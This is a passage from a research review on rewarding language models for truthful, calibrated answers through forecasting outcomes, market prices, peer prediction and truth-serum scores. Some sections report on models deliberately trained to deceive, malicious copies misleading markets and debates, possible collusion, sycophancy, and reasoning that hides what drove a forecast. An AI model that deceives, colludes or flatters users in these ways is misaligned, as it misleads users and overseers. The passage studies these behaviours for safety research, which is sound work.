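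The researchers also simulated trading. For each question, the model bought one share of whichever side was underpriced according to its forecast, at the last quoted price plus one cent. The ReMax version made a profit of $52 on $433 of purchases, while o1 made $39. A forecaster can make money this way even if it is less accurate than the market. If a share costs 50 cents and the true probability is 60%, a forecast of 90% is off by 30 points and the price by only 10, but the model still buys the underpriced side and earns 10 cents on average.

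Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents. The model's bets on those questions won 12 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When prices were close to 0 or 100 cents, the model did no better than chance. Even the untrained model made money, so some of the quoted prices may have been stale. The simulation also ignores how a trader's own orders move the price. Still, the result suggests that the model's forecasts contained some information that the prices did not reflect.

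Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model to find its own evidence instead of giving it fixed headlines. They used 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions and a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active at a time. For each question, the model could run up to three web searches, read pages and look up economic data before submitting a probability. The reward was one minus the Brier score. They hid the market price because models that can see it mostly follow it.

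Live search makes leaks much more likely, so everything the model retrieved went through three filters. The first blocked betting sites and their copies. The second looked for publication dates and removed anything published after the forecast date. The third used another language model, Claude Haiku, to judge whether each remaining result revealed the outcome.

After training, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it submitted an answer almost every time, up from 79%. On 265 test questions, its Brier score was 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better). A difference of 0.002 on so few questions is very weak evidence for the paper's claim that the model beat the frontier, and both models scored slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. The questions were hard because the researchers had kept only those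 priced between 10 and 90 cents, but the market price still scored 0.189.

Training also cut the number of searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. Afifi and colleagues see this as discipline. The model may also have learned that searching seldom helped, because the filters rejected so many pages. In one published example, the model had to forecast on 11 June 2026 whether Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected every page it tried to open, leaving it with old history and an article about the 2024 election. It gave a probability of 20%. No meeting took place, so it earned a Brier score of 0.04, the same score it would have earned for a 20% forecast based on careful research.

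Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, found that such cases are common. They checked 150 research attempts by advanced models on 30 Polymarket questions for mistakes such as overstated evidence or unsupported jumps in probability. The models predicted the right outcome about as often in attempts with mistakes as in attempts without them. If better reasoning produces better forecasts, an outcome reward will eventually favour it, but this may take a very large number of questions.

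The researchers instead ignored outcomes and had another model grade the search, evidence and reasoning. Before this training, they had improved how their model kept notes and taught it to imitate good examples, which together improved its Brier score from 0.221 to 0.162 on 126 Polymarket questions. Rewards from the grader then improved the score to 0.147 with one algorithm and 0.160 with another, GRPO, both still worse than the market's 0.134. Most of the gain therefore came before the grader's rewards, and 126 questions are too few to say much about the smaller gain that followed.

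Ye and colleagues turned 1,028 Polymarket events into 3,965 training tasks by having a model forecast the same event on several dates. The model could search only the news available on each date, and the researchers scored every forecast against the final result. A forecast can fail because the model didn't find the evidence or because it drew the wrong probability from what it found, and the reward penalises both. When the researchers had one version of the model forecast from evidence gathered by another, they found that training had improved both how the model searched and how it judged probabilities.

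On the main test set, the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and accuracy rose from 42% to 51%. A uniform guess scores 0.771 here, not 0.25, because many questions had more than two possible answers and this version of the score adds up the errors on all of them. Training on forecasts of the same question from several dates beat training on one date, but it doesn't remove the noise, because four forecasts of one election still share a single outcome.

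### Training on prices

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis, argues that this noise is serious enough to make prices the better reward. The argument starts with a simulation built from school mathematics problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. Levy treated each answer as a percentage and trained copies of a small Qwen model in three ways:

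- The exact answer set the reward, as if the developer knew the true probability.
- A weighted coin flip set the reward. A problem with the answer 60 had a 60% chance of counting as 100 and otherwise counted as 0.
- The model earned a reward only for writing its answer in the right format.

After 512 problems, the copy trained on exact answers got about 75% right and the copy trained only on format got about 67.5%. Copies trained on coin-flip rewards averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. These noisy rewards didn't improve accuracy and may have reduced it.

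The simulation is biased in favour of prices in two ways. First, the exact answers had no error, while real prices are often several points off. Second, Levy kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The formula above implies that when a coin flip sets the reward, this division pushes the model towards 100 on a problem whose answer is 60. With a fixed label, it changes the size of the training steps but not which answer scores best, so it put only the coin-flip copies at a disadvantage.

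For the main experiment, Levy took the 512 Polymarket markets with the highest volume and gave Qwen models a short summary of recent news about each. The reward was

m ln f + (1 − m) ln(1 − f),

which is the logarithmic score averaged over the two outcomes, with the market price as the probability. None of the questions had to resolve. The scores below are on the last 128 questions, and closer to zero is better.

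| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | not trained |

All three trained models beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. Always forecasting 50% would score −0.69 whatever the market price, which is only slightly worse than Claude's score and much better than the untrained Qwen models' scores. The score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and part of the trained models' improvement probably came from making fewer of them. With longer news summaries, Claude improved more than the trained models did.

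Larger Qwen models ended up no better than smaller ones, which Levy attributes to the summaries they were given. One summary contained the false claim that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had already collapsed in a way that met the market's conditions. Even after training on market prices, the model relied on this summary and answered 100%, while the market price was under 1%.

Levy scored the models only against prices, not outcomes, which is a more basic limit. If political contracts priced at 70 cents come true 83% of the time, a forecast of 70% gets the best possible score and the more accurate forecast of 83% loses points. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to predict prices in busy markets, where prices are most likely to be accurate, but not that its forecasts of outcomes were more accurate than Claude's.

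In a note added in October 2026, Levy reports that four of the news summaries contained the market price or a figure close to it. Even if all four belonged to the last 128 questions, they could explain at most 0.16 of the gap to Claude, which was at least 0.2. Claude was also given the same summaries. Levy regrets not choosing test questions from a later period than the training questions, though he believes this made little difference.

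The thesis also describes a failed attempt to train on outcomes. Levy gave the models resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus and let them read old versions of Wikipedia articles, but the models ended up answering 50% to everything. GRPO can't easily change this behavior, because identical answers earn identical rewards and leave nothing to reinforce. Levy blamed the noise in the outcomes, but according to the 2026 note, keeping the division weakened these results. Turtel and colleagues' success with 10,000 questions also shows that noise alone doesn't prevent learning.

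None of these projects used a corrected algorithm to train two versions of the same model on the same questions, one rewarded by outcomes and the other by prices, and then scored both on later outcomes. Until someone does, the case for using prices instead of outcomes rests mainly on the arithmetic and depends on how large the price errors are.

### Mixing the two rewards

A developer who has both a price and an outcome can use both. Suppose the label is a weighted average, with weight w on the price and the rest on the average of N similar outcomes. The expected squared error is smallest when

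w = V / (V + (m − t)²), where V = t(1 − t)/N.

If the true probability t is 0.60 and the market price m is 0.55, the best mixture of the price and the average outcome gives the price 99% of the weight when there is one outcome, 50% when there are 96, and 9% when there are 1,000. At 96 outcomes, the mixture has half the expected squared error of the price or the average outcome alone. The developer doesn't know t, but can use past rulings to estimate how far prices in a subject are typically off.

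Lee and colleagues suggest keeping the outcome reward and adding a penalty for straying from the price, measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the outcome reward is the logarithmic score and the penalty is the divergence of the forecast from the price, multiplied by a constant λ, the best forecast is

(t + λm)/(1 + λ).

At λ = 1, the model in the example would learn to output 57.5%. Lee and colleagues would make the penalty smaller for markets with few traders. This would also limit the damage from the thin markets that are easiest to manipulate.

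In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues picked training examples with a rule that accepted any forecast between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the price was 60%, the rule accepted forecasts from 60% to 75% when the event happened and from 45% to 60% when it didn't, so a forecast of exactly 60% was accepted either way. If this rule were used as a reward, the model's safest strategy would be to repeat the price, even when it had good reason to disagree.

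A later price can also serve as the label for an earlier forecast. For example, a rocket launch might have a 50% chance of success as of December. In February a test goes well or badly, with equal chances, and the probability moves to 80% or 20%. A February price that matches the new probability is right on average as a label for the December forecast. It is available before the final outcome and is much less affected by luck, with a variance of 0.3² = 0.09 compared with 0.25 for the outcome. Lee and colleagues found in simulations that such a label sometimes works better than both the original price and the outcome.

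Later prices would also let developers train on claims that have not resolved. For claims with no market, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English teaching, Lee and colleagues would use an estimate the model itself makes later, with more information. This would cover many more of the claims people ask about, but the reward would be only as good as the model's later judgement.

### Whether forecasting practice carries over to ordinary answers

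Better forecasts are useful in themselves, but a developer who wants truthful models needs the training to improve answers about medicine, law or history too. Few experiments test this directly, and most of those measure calibration.

There is some reason to hope that what models learn from forecasting will carry over to other questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models invent facts partly because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of someone's birthday therefore scores better on average by guessing. When they asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Proper scoring rules remove this incentive by penalizing false confidence, and forecasting questions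 include many where confidence isn't justified.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. They generated about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a given date, and added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters to name an answer and state its probability. Although the model was trained only on forecasts, it also became better calibrated on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and on two sets of academic questions, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

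Calibration can improve without any gain in knowledge. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained with a Brier reward on mathematics alone. On SimpleQA, it was about as well calibrated as much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it got very few answers right. A model that gives each answer 5% confidence and is right 5% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though 95% of its answers are false. Such a model serves users better than one that sounds sure, but only if they see the confidence figure or the model declines to answer.

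This result also suggests that markets are not essential. Training on mathematics problems, which have instant and reliable answers, seems to teach models a similar lesson about confidence. Questions from prediction markets may be a poor choice. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model only on 20,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Manifold, its score on open-ended forecasts rose only from −0.009 to 0.004, where zero is the score for claiming no confidence in any answer. Training on the same number of news questions raised it to 0.086. A model can get half of all yes-or-no questions right by luck, so training on them often rewards bad reasoning. If training on market questions barely improves other forecasts, it may not help much with tasks less like forecasting, such as explaining contract law.

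A developer who only wants better probabilities can also correct them after the model produces them. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes a small separate model that adjusts another model's forecasts. On 3,208 Kalshi questions, the adjusted forecasts had better Brier scores and calibration than those of models specially trained to forecast. The adjustment doesn't change the original model's behaviour, so it can't make that model's ordinary answers more truthful.

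There is even less evidence on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reviews evidence that training on human ratings can make models adjust their confidence to agree with the user. An outcome reward doesn't encourage this, because the user's opinion of a forecast doesn't affect the reward. But the forecasting experiments described here weren't designed to measure sycophancy, and their questions don't include a user's opinion. A model could forecast without bias when asked for a probability and still agree with whatever a user believes in conversation.

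### Calibrated numbers and honest statements

These rewards directly score a model's forecast, but not the explanation before it or the model's answers when nobody asks for a forecast. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts therefore don't guarantee that the model's assertions are honest.

Chandak and colleagues' choice of reward shows how the two goals can conflict. With only a Brier-type reward, a model that gives an answer with probability t of being correct, and reports t, has an expected reward of t². For a guess that is 10% likely to be right, that is 0.01, hardly more than the zero for saying "Unknown" with no confidence. The model learned to say "Unknown" about 40% of the time. The researchers wanted more attempts at hard questions, so they added a point for every correct answer. This raised the expected reward for the same guess to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

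The reward for the stated probability is still proper, because the extra point doesn't depend on that probability. But the model now answers almost every question, and its honesty depends entirely on the probability it states. The researchers suggest replacing answers with "I do not know" when the stated probability is below 10%. Under that rule, the model would still give an answer it rated at 12%, and if it were calibrated, such answers would be wrong about 88% of the time.

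The same training made the model's forecasts more consistent on most logical tests but less consistent on negation. The probabilities of a claim and its opposite should add up to 100%, but violations of this rule rose by 37% to 46%, depending on the measure. A model that gives 70% to a claim and 45% to its opposite can't be reporting a single belief. Outcome rewards score each question separately, so the training doesn't directly correct this.

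Training a model to estimate its accuracy also differs from training it to report how settled it is on an answer. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the two in GPT-4.1-mini. One version learned to state a confidence that matched how often it gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. A second learned to match how often answers with that much consistency had been correct. The second version's expected calibration error (ECE) was lower by 0.27, but it was no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The first arguably reported more faithfully how settled the model was, but it was overconfident because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

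In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to forecast. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct. The probe had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence (lower is better). When the model's stated confidence was 93%, its answers were correct only 70% of the time.

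This can be explained without assuming that the model was hiding its doubts. The probe had learned from past outcomes how to adjust the model's stated confidence, which anyone with a record of rulings could do. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the probe and the stated confidence each ranked the right one higher about 76% of the time. There is better evidence of unstated knowledge in GLM-4.5-Air, which the researchers did not modify. For that model, the probe ranked the right answer higher 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the stated confidence.

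The forecasting model's explanations did not reliably show what had influenced its forecasts. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from its prompt one at a time. In 460 cases the forecast changed by more than 5 percentage points, and in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated runs on the same prompt. An auditor reading the reasoning in those 107 cases would not have known that the missing article mattered. When a larger version of the model answered without any reasoning, its answer matched its usual one on about two-thirds of the questions. Much of the reasoning may therefore only support a conclusion that the model has already reached.

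When the researchers added a fabricated article, the model relied on it far too often but usually cited it. It changed its forecast to fit the article and cited it on 81% of 489 questions, and followed the article without mentioning it on only 2.5%. Outcome rewards may even encourage this reliance if nearly all the articles in training are genuine, because believing them then earns the model a higher reward. A developer could add false articles to the training questions so that outcome rewards penalise the model for believing them.

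## Experiments in which models price and judge one another's answers

Outcome rewards can't be assigned until there is a ruling, and price rewards require people willing to trade. Language models could replace those people, since they will judge any claim, however obscure, and cost much less than experts. Several groups have tested this with models in every role. They nearly always used questions with known answers so they could check whether the rewards had gone to true statements.

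### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, turned peer prediction into a training reward. One model, the source, answers a question, and another, the target, answers it separately. A third model, the expert, predicts the target's answer twice, once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it. The source's score is

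ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer),

where P is the probability the expert gives to the target's exact text. The score is positive if the source's answer made the target's answer easier to predict. The expert also sees three earlier questions with both models' answers, which show how each of them tends to respond. It never sees the correct answer.

In slides about the work, Qiu and colleagues use a puzzle from a 1982 college entrance exam. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn? The obvious answer is 3, which the exam's setters also believed, but the correct answer is 4. Suppose the expert starts out 70% confident that the target will say 3. Seeing the source say 3 raises this to 80%, and seeing the source say 4 lowers it to 47%. The source then scores:

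| | Target says 3 | Target says 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Source says 3 | 0.13 | −0.41 |
| Source says 4 | −0.41 | 0.58 |

The source scores highest when it and the target agree on the rarer answer. But if the target has made the usual mistake, the source scores higher by making it too. Qiu and colleagues hope that a source that understands the puzzle can also reveal where others will go wrong. The answers in their experiments were hundreds of words long, so a good explanation might help the expert predict a mistaken target's answer, if the expert can follow it.

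For the training experiment, the researchers deliberately damaged Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to undo the damage with direct preference optimization (DPO) on 120,000 pairs of answers, which trains a model to favor the high-scoring answer in each pair over the low-scoring one. Four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, acted as sources and targets. The expert, SmolLM-135M, was about 60 times smaller. The 37,079 questions covered 85 subjects.

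This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model rate the answers directly. But it barely changed an ordinary, unspoiled Llama model. The experiment therefore shows that the reward can get a model to return to answers it already knew, but it doesn't show that the reward can teach the model better ones. Three of the four copies also had no instructions to deceive, so a reward for resembling the majority might have worked as well.

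Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could tell honest copies of a model from deceptive ones. When one model simply rated another's answers, its ratings were worse than random guessing if the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the expert's size. The researchers suggest that a strong expert can work out the target's answer alone, while a weak one relies on the source, so a misleading answer does more harm to its predictions. They found the same trend with the question-answering model that Wen and colleagues had trained by ordinary RLHF, which had learned to mislead people without being told to.

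The honest copy outscored the deceptive one on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on which models were paired; chance would give 50%. The worst result came from a 3-billion-parameter expert scoring a larger model and the best from a 7-billion-parameter expert scoring a smaller one, which is the reverse of the general trend.

A truthfulness reward also has to favour correct answers over honest mistakes. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct.

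| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Rating the answer directly |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong label tend to look low, but that doesn't explain the negative ones. With the largest expert, wrong answers scored higher on average than right ones, so a developer who chose that expert would have rewarded mistakes. The researchers sensibly recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, which means the method still needs some rulings on which answers are right.

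Performance also varied by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Developers least need such a reward in mathematics, because they can often check the answers mechanically.

The reward can also fail if many of the models deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, honest answers scored higher when one participant deceived, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three did. With a much smaller expert, honest answers scored higher when one or two participants deceived, and results were mixed when three did. The proof that honesty is an equilibrium covers only the case where one model deceives alone, and the researchers list collusion as an open problem.

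*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar score to ordinary models. Three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters answered mathematics problems in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer served as the reference. The earlier models then trained on their own answers, with less weight on answers that had made the reference easier to predict. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three tests, although the training used no answer key.

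It isn't obvious why this worked. Training on an answer makes a model more likely to repeat it, so these weights seem to favour the answers that agreed least with the reference. The improvement may have come from the last model in the sequence, which trains on an answer it wrote after reading the others. The models take turns in that position. The researchers report that ordinary self-training and majority voting don't explain the gains.

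### Truth serum against sycophancy

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian truth serum to discourage a model from telling users what they want to hear. Each of their 1,000 true-or-false questions came with a user's opinion. For each training question, SmolLM3-3B wrote 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true". The reward was the truth serum score, with the 64 responses as the crowd.

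Suppose a user insists that a false claim is true. Forty of the 64 responses (62.5%) agree, but all 64 predict that 75% will agree. "True" is less common than predicted, so it scores ln(0.625/0.75) = −0.18, while "false" scores ln(0.375/0.25) = 0.41. Training therefore moves the model towards "false". If the responses had predicted only 50% agreement, "true" would have been more common than predicted, and training would have encouraged sycophancy. The truth serum guards against this by separately rewarding accurate predictions.

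On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the opinion stated rose from 80% to 93%. The researchers also trained the same model with other rewards and methods, and the table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Training signal | Needs correct answers | Answers that changed | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
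| Full truth serum | No | −19 | +13 |
| Its score for answers alone | No | +24 | −29 |
| Its score for predictions alone | No | −14 | +11 |
| Peer truth serum | No | −15 | +14 |
| Robust truth serum | No | +11 | −13 |
| Reward for correct answers | Yes | −18 | +17 |
| Imitating correct answers | Yes | −23 | +22 |

The truth serum reduced sycophancy about as much as a reward for correct answers did. Imitating correct answers worked slightly better and took about one-eightieth of the computing. The researchers therefore recommend the truth serum for developers who have plenty of computing power but few correct answers.

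It is unclear why the method works. Rewarding only the predictions, which puts no direct pressure on the answers, worked nearly as well as rewarding the full score. Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain this, though they note that the prompt tells the model it will earn more for an answer that is more common than expected, which might discourage agreement by itself. They suspect that giving larger rewards for rarer answers matters most. The peer truth serum does this by giving a larger reward for matching another response when the answer has been rare in the past. The robust version, which rewards a match regardless of the answer, failed.

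When the researchers rewarded only the answers, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question. Such a model never changes its answer under pressure, so its sycophancy score can look perfect, and only its accuracy of about 50% reveals the problem. A run with Phi-3 collapsed in the same way, and the researchers used a hand-picked earlier version. The reward hardly changed how often Llama, Qwen and Gemma models gave in on the true-or-false questions under an ordinary prompt, although all five models held their positions longer in a separate test of repeated pressure. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

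The accuracy gains depend on the model already knowing the answer. Mytsyk and colleagues state that their results are not evidence about correctness, because the reward would preserve a false belief as readily as a true one. The reward trains honesty, which improves truthfulness only when the honest answer is also true.

### Two copies of a model and one price

*AI safety via market making*, Hubinger's proposal, has one model predict a person's final opinion while another argues against the prediction. *From Competition to Coordination*, by Gho and colleagues, tested a simplified version with no human:

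1. A market maker, which is a language model, judges a claim, explains its reasoning and states a probability.
2. A trader, which is another copy of the same model, writes the argument it expects to move that probability furthest.
3. The market maker gives a new judgement after reading all the trader's arguments so far.
4. The loop ends when the last three probabilities lie within 20 percentage points of each other, or after ten judgements.

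The researchers assigned these roles through prompts and did not train either copy. They compared the market maker's last answer with its first on five tests. The tests cover common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday moral dilemmas (Scruples), general reasoning (CommonsenseQA 2.0), and two kinds of moral judgement from a collection called ETHICS. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

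| Models | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Results varied widely around the averages. Llama 70B gained 17 points on TruthfulQA, and Qwen 14B gained 20 on the justice test. But accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test, and 20 of those losses were outside the Qwen family. The larger of OpenAI's two open models lost accuracy on every test except TruthfulQA.

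One reason for the losses is that the trader's goal is to move the price, whether towards the truth or away from it. If the market maker is 90% confident in a claim, the trader can move the price by up to 90 points by arguing against the claim but only 10 by arguing for it, so it will usually argue against the market maker's current view. This helps only if the market maker is easier to talk out of false beliefs than true ones, and if it had enough false beliefs to begin with.

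Suppose the trader leads the market maker to correct 40% of its wrong answers and abandon 10% of its right ones. A market maker that starts at 70% accuracy gains 12 percentage points and loses 7. One that starts at 90% gains 4 and loses 9, so the same trader lowers its accuracy. The results only partly fit this pattern. Among the Qwen models, the 8-billion-parameter model gained most on average, and the larger ones gained less. Gho and colleagues suggest that large models had less room to improve and were too confident to revise their answers. Among the Llama models, however, the largest gained most.

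The stopping rule is also loose, since a market maker that goes from 45% to 60% and back to 45% meets it even though its verdict changed twice. Using one model in both roles is another weakness, because the trader probably shares the market maker's misconceptions and may have no good argument against them. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only pairs of identical models and assumed the trader would argue in good faith, even though its goal could encourage deceptive arguments.

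### Ten copies in a market

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) built a market closer to the ones people use. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each starting with $100, traded through an LMSR with b = 100. Each question offered one correct and one incorrect answer from TruthfulQA. The copies saw the current price and bet on an answer only if their confidence in it exceeded its price. A copy that was 95% confident at a price of 50 cents would stake 45% of its money. The copies traded for three rounds on each of 50 questions and kept their winnings from one question to the next.

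The market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy answering alone. The margin of error on the market's score was about 5 points, so the result doesn't show that trading made the answers worse, but it doesn't suggest an improvement either. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 traders all scored between 66% and 70%.

The copies failed to help each other because they made the same mistakes. Begin and colleagues recorded whether each copy got each question right or wrong, and found an average correlation of 0.70 between the errors of any two copies. With N forecasters and an error correlation of r, the number of independent forecasters that would be equally informative is

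N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

For ten copies this gives about 1.4. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the formula's result cannot exceed 1/r, which is also about 1.4. The formula comes from survey sampling and treats a forecast as a simple average, so it only approximates what a market does.

Watching the same price could also have made the copies agree. When the researchers ran copies of Llama separately with no market, the correlation was 0.59, which makes them equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. Most of the shared error therefore came from the model rather than trading.

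### Why preference training makes copies more alike

Begin and colleagues trace much of this correlation to preference training, which includes RLHF and DPO. They compared published versions of the same models from before and after DPO.

| Model | Error correlation before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64% | 67% |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 0.47 | 0.75 | 68% | 78% |
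| Princeton's Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54% | 59% |

The correlation rose in all three models. The Princeton comparison is the weakest, because a model that is right 54% of the time on two-way questions is close to guessing, and random guesses are uncorrelated. The Tülu models started well above chance, and their correlation still rose a lot. Preference training rewards the answers that raters like best, so the model concentrates on a few of them and its copies differ less.

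Error correlation between copies of one model mainly measures how consistently the model answers, so a higher correlation doesn't mean that the model became worse. A model that gave the same answer to a question every time would have an error correlation of 1, even if 95% of its answers were right. The larger Tülu model became 10 points more accurate but also more repetitive, so a second answer from it adds less information.

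Making the answers more random reduces the correlation but doesn't add knowledge. When the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy fell from 71% to 69%. At 1.5, the correlation was 0.21 and accuracy was 62%. Giving the ten traders different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, cut the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. The market's accuracy rose from 70% to 73%, though the difference could be luck.

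### Mixing models, and comparing markets with debate

Across four families of models, the average error correlation was 0.40 between different models and 0.68 between copies of the same one. Mixing models is worth doing, but the gain is limited. Begin and colleagues estimate that mixing Llama and Qwen made ten traders equivalent to about 2.3 independent forecasters, up from 1.4. At a correlation of 0.40, the formula gives a maximum of 2.5, however many models join.

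The researchers also compared the market with a debate, in which ten copies answered, read each other's reasons and answered again. They told some copies to work out the truth and then bet or argue against it.

| Honest and malicious copies | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 and 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 and 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 and 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

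Debate did better than the market when most copies were honest, perhaps because reasons carry more information than prices. It did worse when most were malicious, because misleading arguments then spread faster than other copies could correct them. *From Competition to Coordination* reports the opposite ranking for honest models, with market making up to 8% more accurate than debate, but in that design the trader also gives reasons. Having a model reconsider on its own is no substitute for either method. When Begin and colleagues had a single copy revise its answers over three rounds, its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 76% to 67%.

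One of their results appears to support Hanson and Oprea's claim that manipulators can make prices more accurate. With two honest and eight malicious copies, market accuracy rose from 55% to 77% when the malicious copies skipped bets where the true answer already cost more than 65 cents. Begin and colleagues conclude that attackers are deterred by the cost of overturning a price that already strongly favours one answer. But the program that decided when to skip a bet knew the true answer, which a real attacker might not. The malicious copies also bet against what they believed, so whenever they shared the honest copies' mistake, their bets pushed the price towards the truth. This probably explains how a market of mostly malicious copies was more accurate than a single honest model.

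### When agreement is evidence of truth

Questions that people often get wrong, such as those in TruthfulQA, may exaggerate how often models share errors, but tests on other subjects have also found shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When several models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option. A majority vote was right on 84% of the questions and the best single model on 91%, though at least one model was right on 98%.

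Models that judge how prediction markets should resolve also share errors. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) combined GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama. Their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, and combining them improved accuracy by 1 percentage point, compared with the roughly 9 points that independent errors would have allowed. If a developer used such a panel both to trade and to resolve markets, the prices and outcomes could agree but both be wrong.

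Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tried five ways of combining answers from five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, using 25 answers per model. None consistently beat a single answer. One method picks the answer that is more common than the models predicted, which is the same idea as the truth serum. On a small set of expert-level questions, it was wrong so often that choosing the opposite answer was right 80% of the time. The models were better at predicting what other models would say than at identifying what was true, which is a problem for any reward that depends on such predictions.

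To test whether shared knowledge explained the agreement, the researchers gave models strings of random characters and had them choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet the choices of some pairs of models still correlated at up to 0.35. Models evidently share answering habits as well as knowledge, and rewarding agreement could reinforce both.

Agreement between models can be good evidence on some kinds of question. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had a group of different models choose among 12 solutions that one strong model had written. In the main comparison, their consensus was the best selection method on every test that still left room for improvement. On one test it reached 57% accuracy, compared with 37% for the strong model's own most common answer. The benefit came from models whose errors differed. A difficult calculation can go wrong in many ways, so two models that make separate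 mistakes will seldom reach the same wrong number. On a true-or-false claim, however, all mistaken models will agree, because there is only one wrong answer.

More elaborate payment rules don't remove this problem. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) proposes a payment based on the determinant of a table that counts how often two models give each pair of verdicts. For example, if both say "true" on 45 of 100 claims, both say "false" on 40, and they disagree 5 times one way and 10 the other, the determinant is 45 × 40 − 5 × 10 = 1,750. If one model always says "true", the determinant is zero, and so is the payment. But if half the claims are long, and both models call every long claim true and every short one false, the determinant rises to 2,500. The paper's proof that honesty earns the most compares honest reports only with distorted versions of the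 same reports, so it doesn't cover two models that both judge by length instead.

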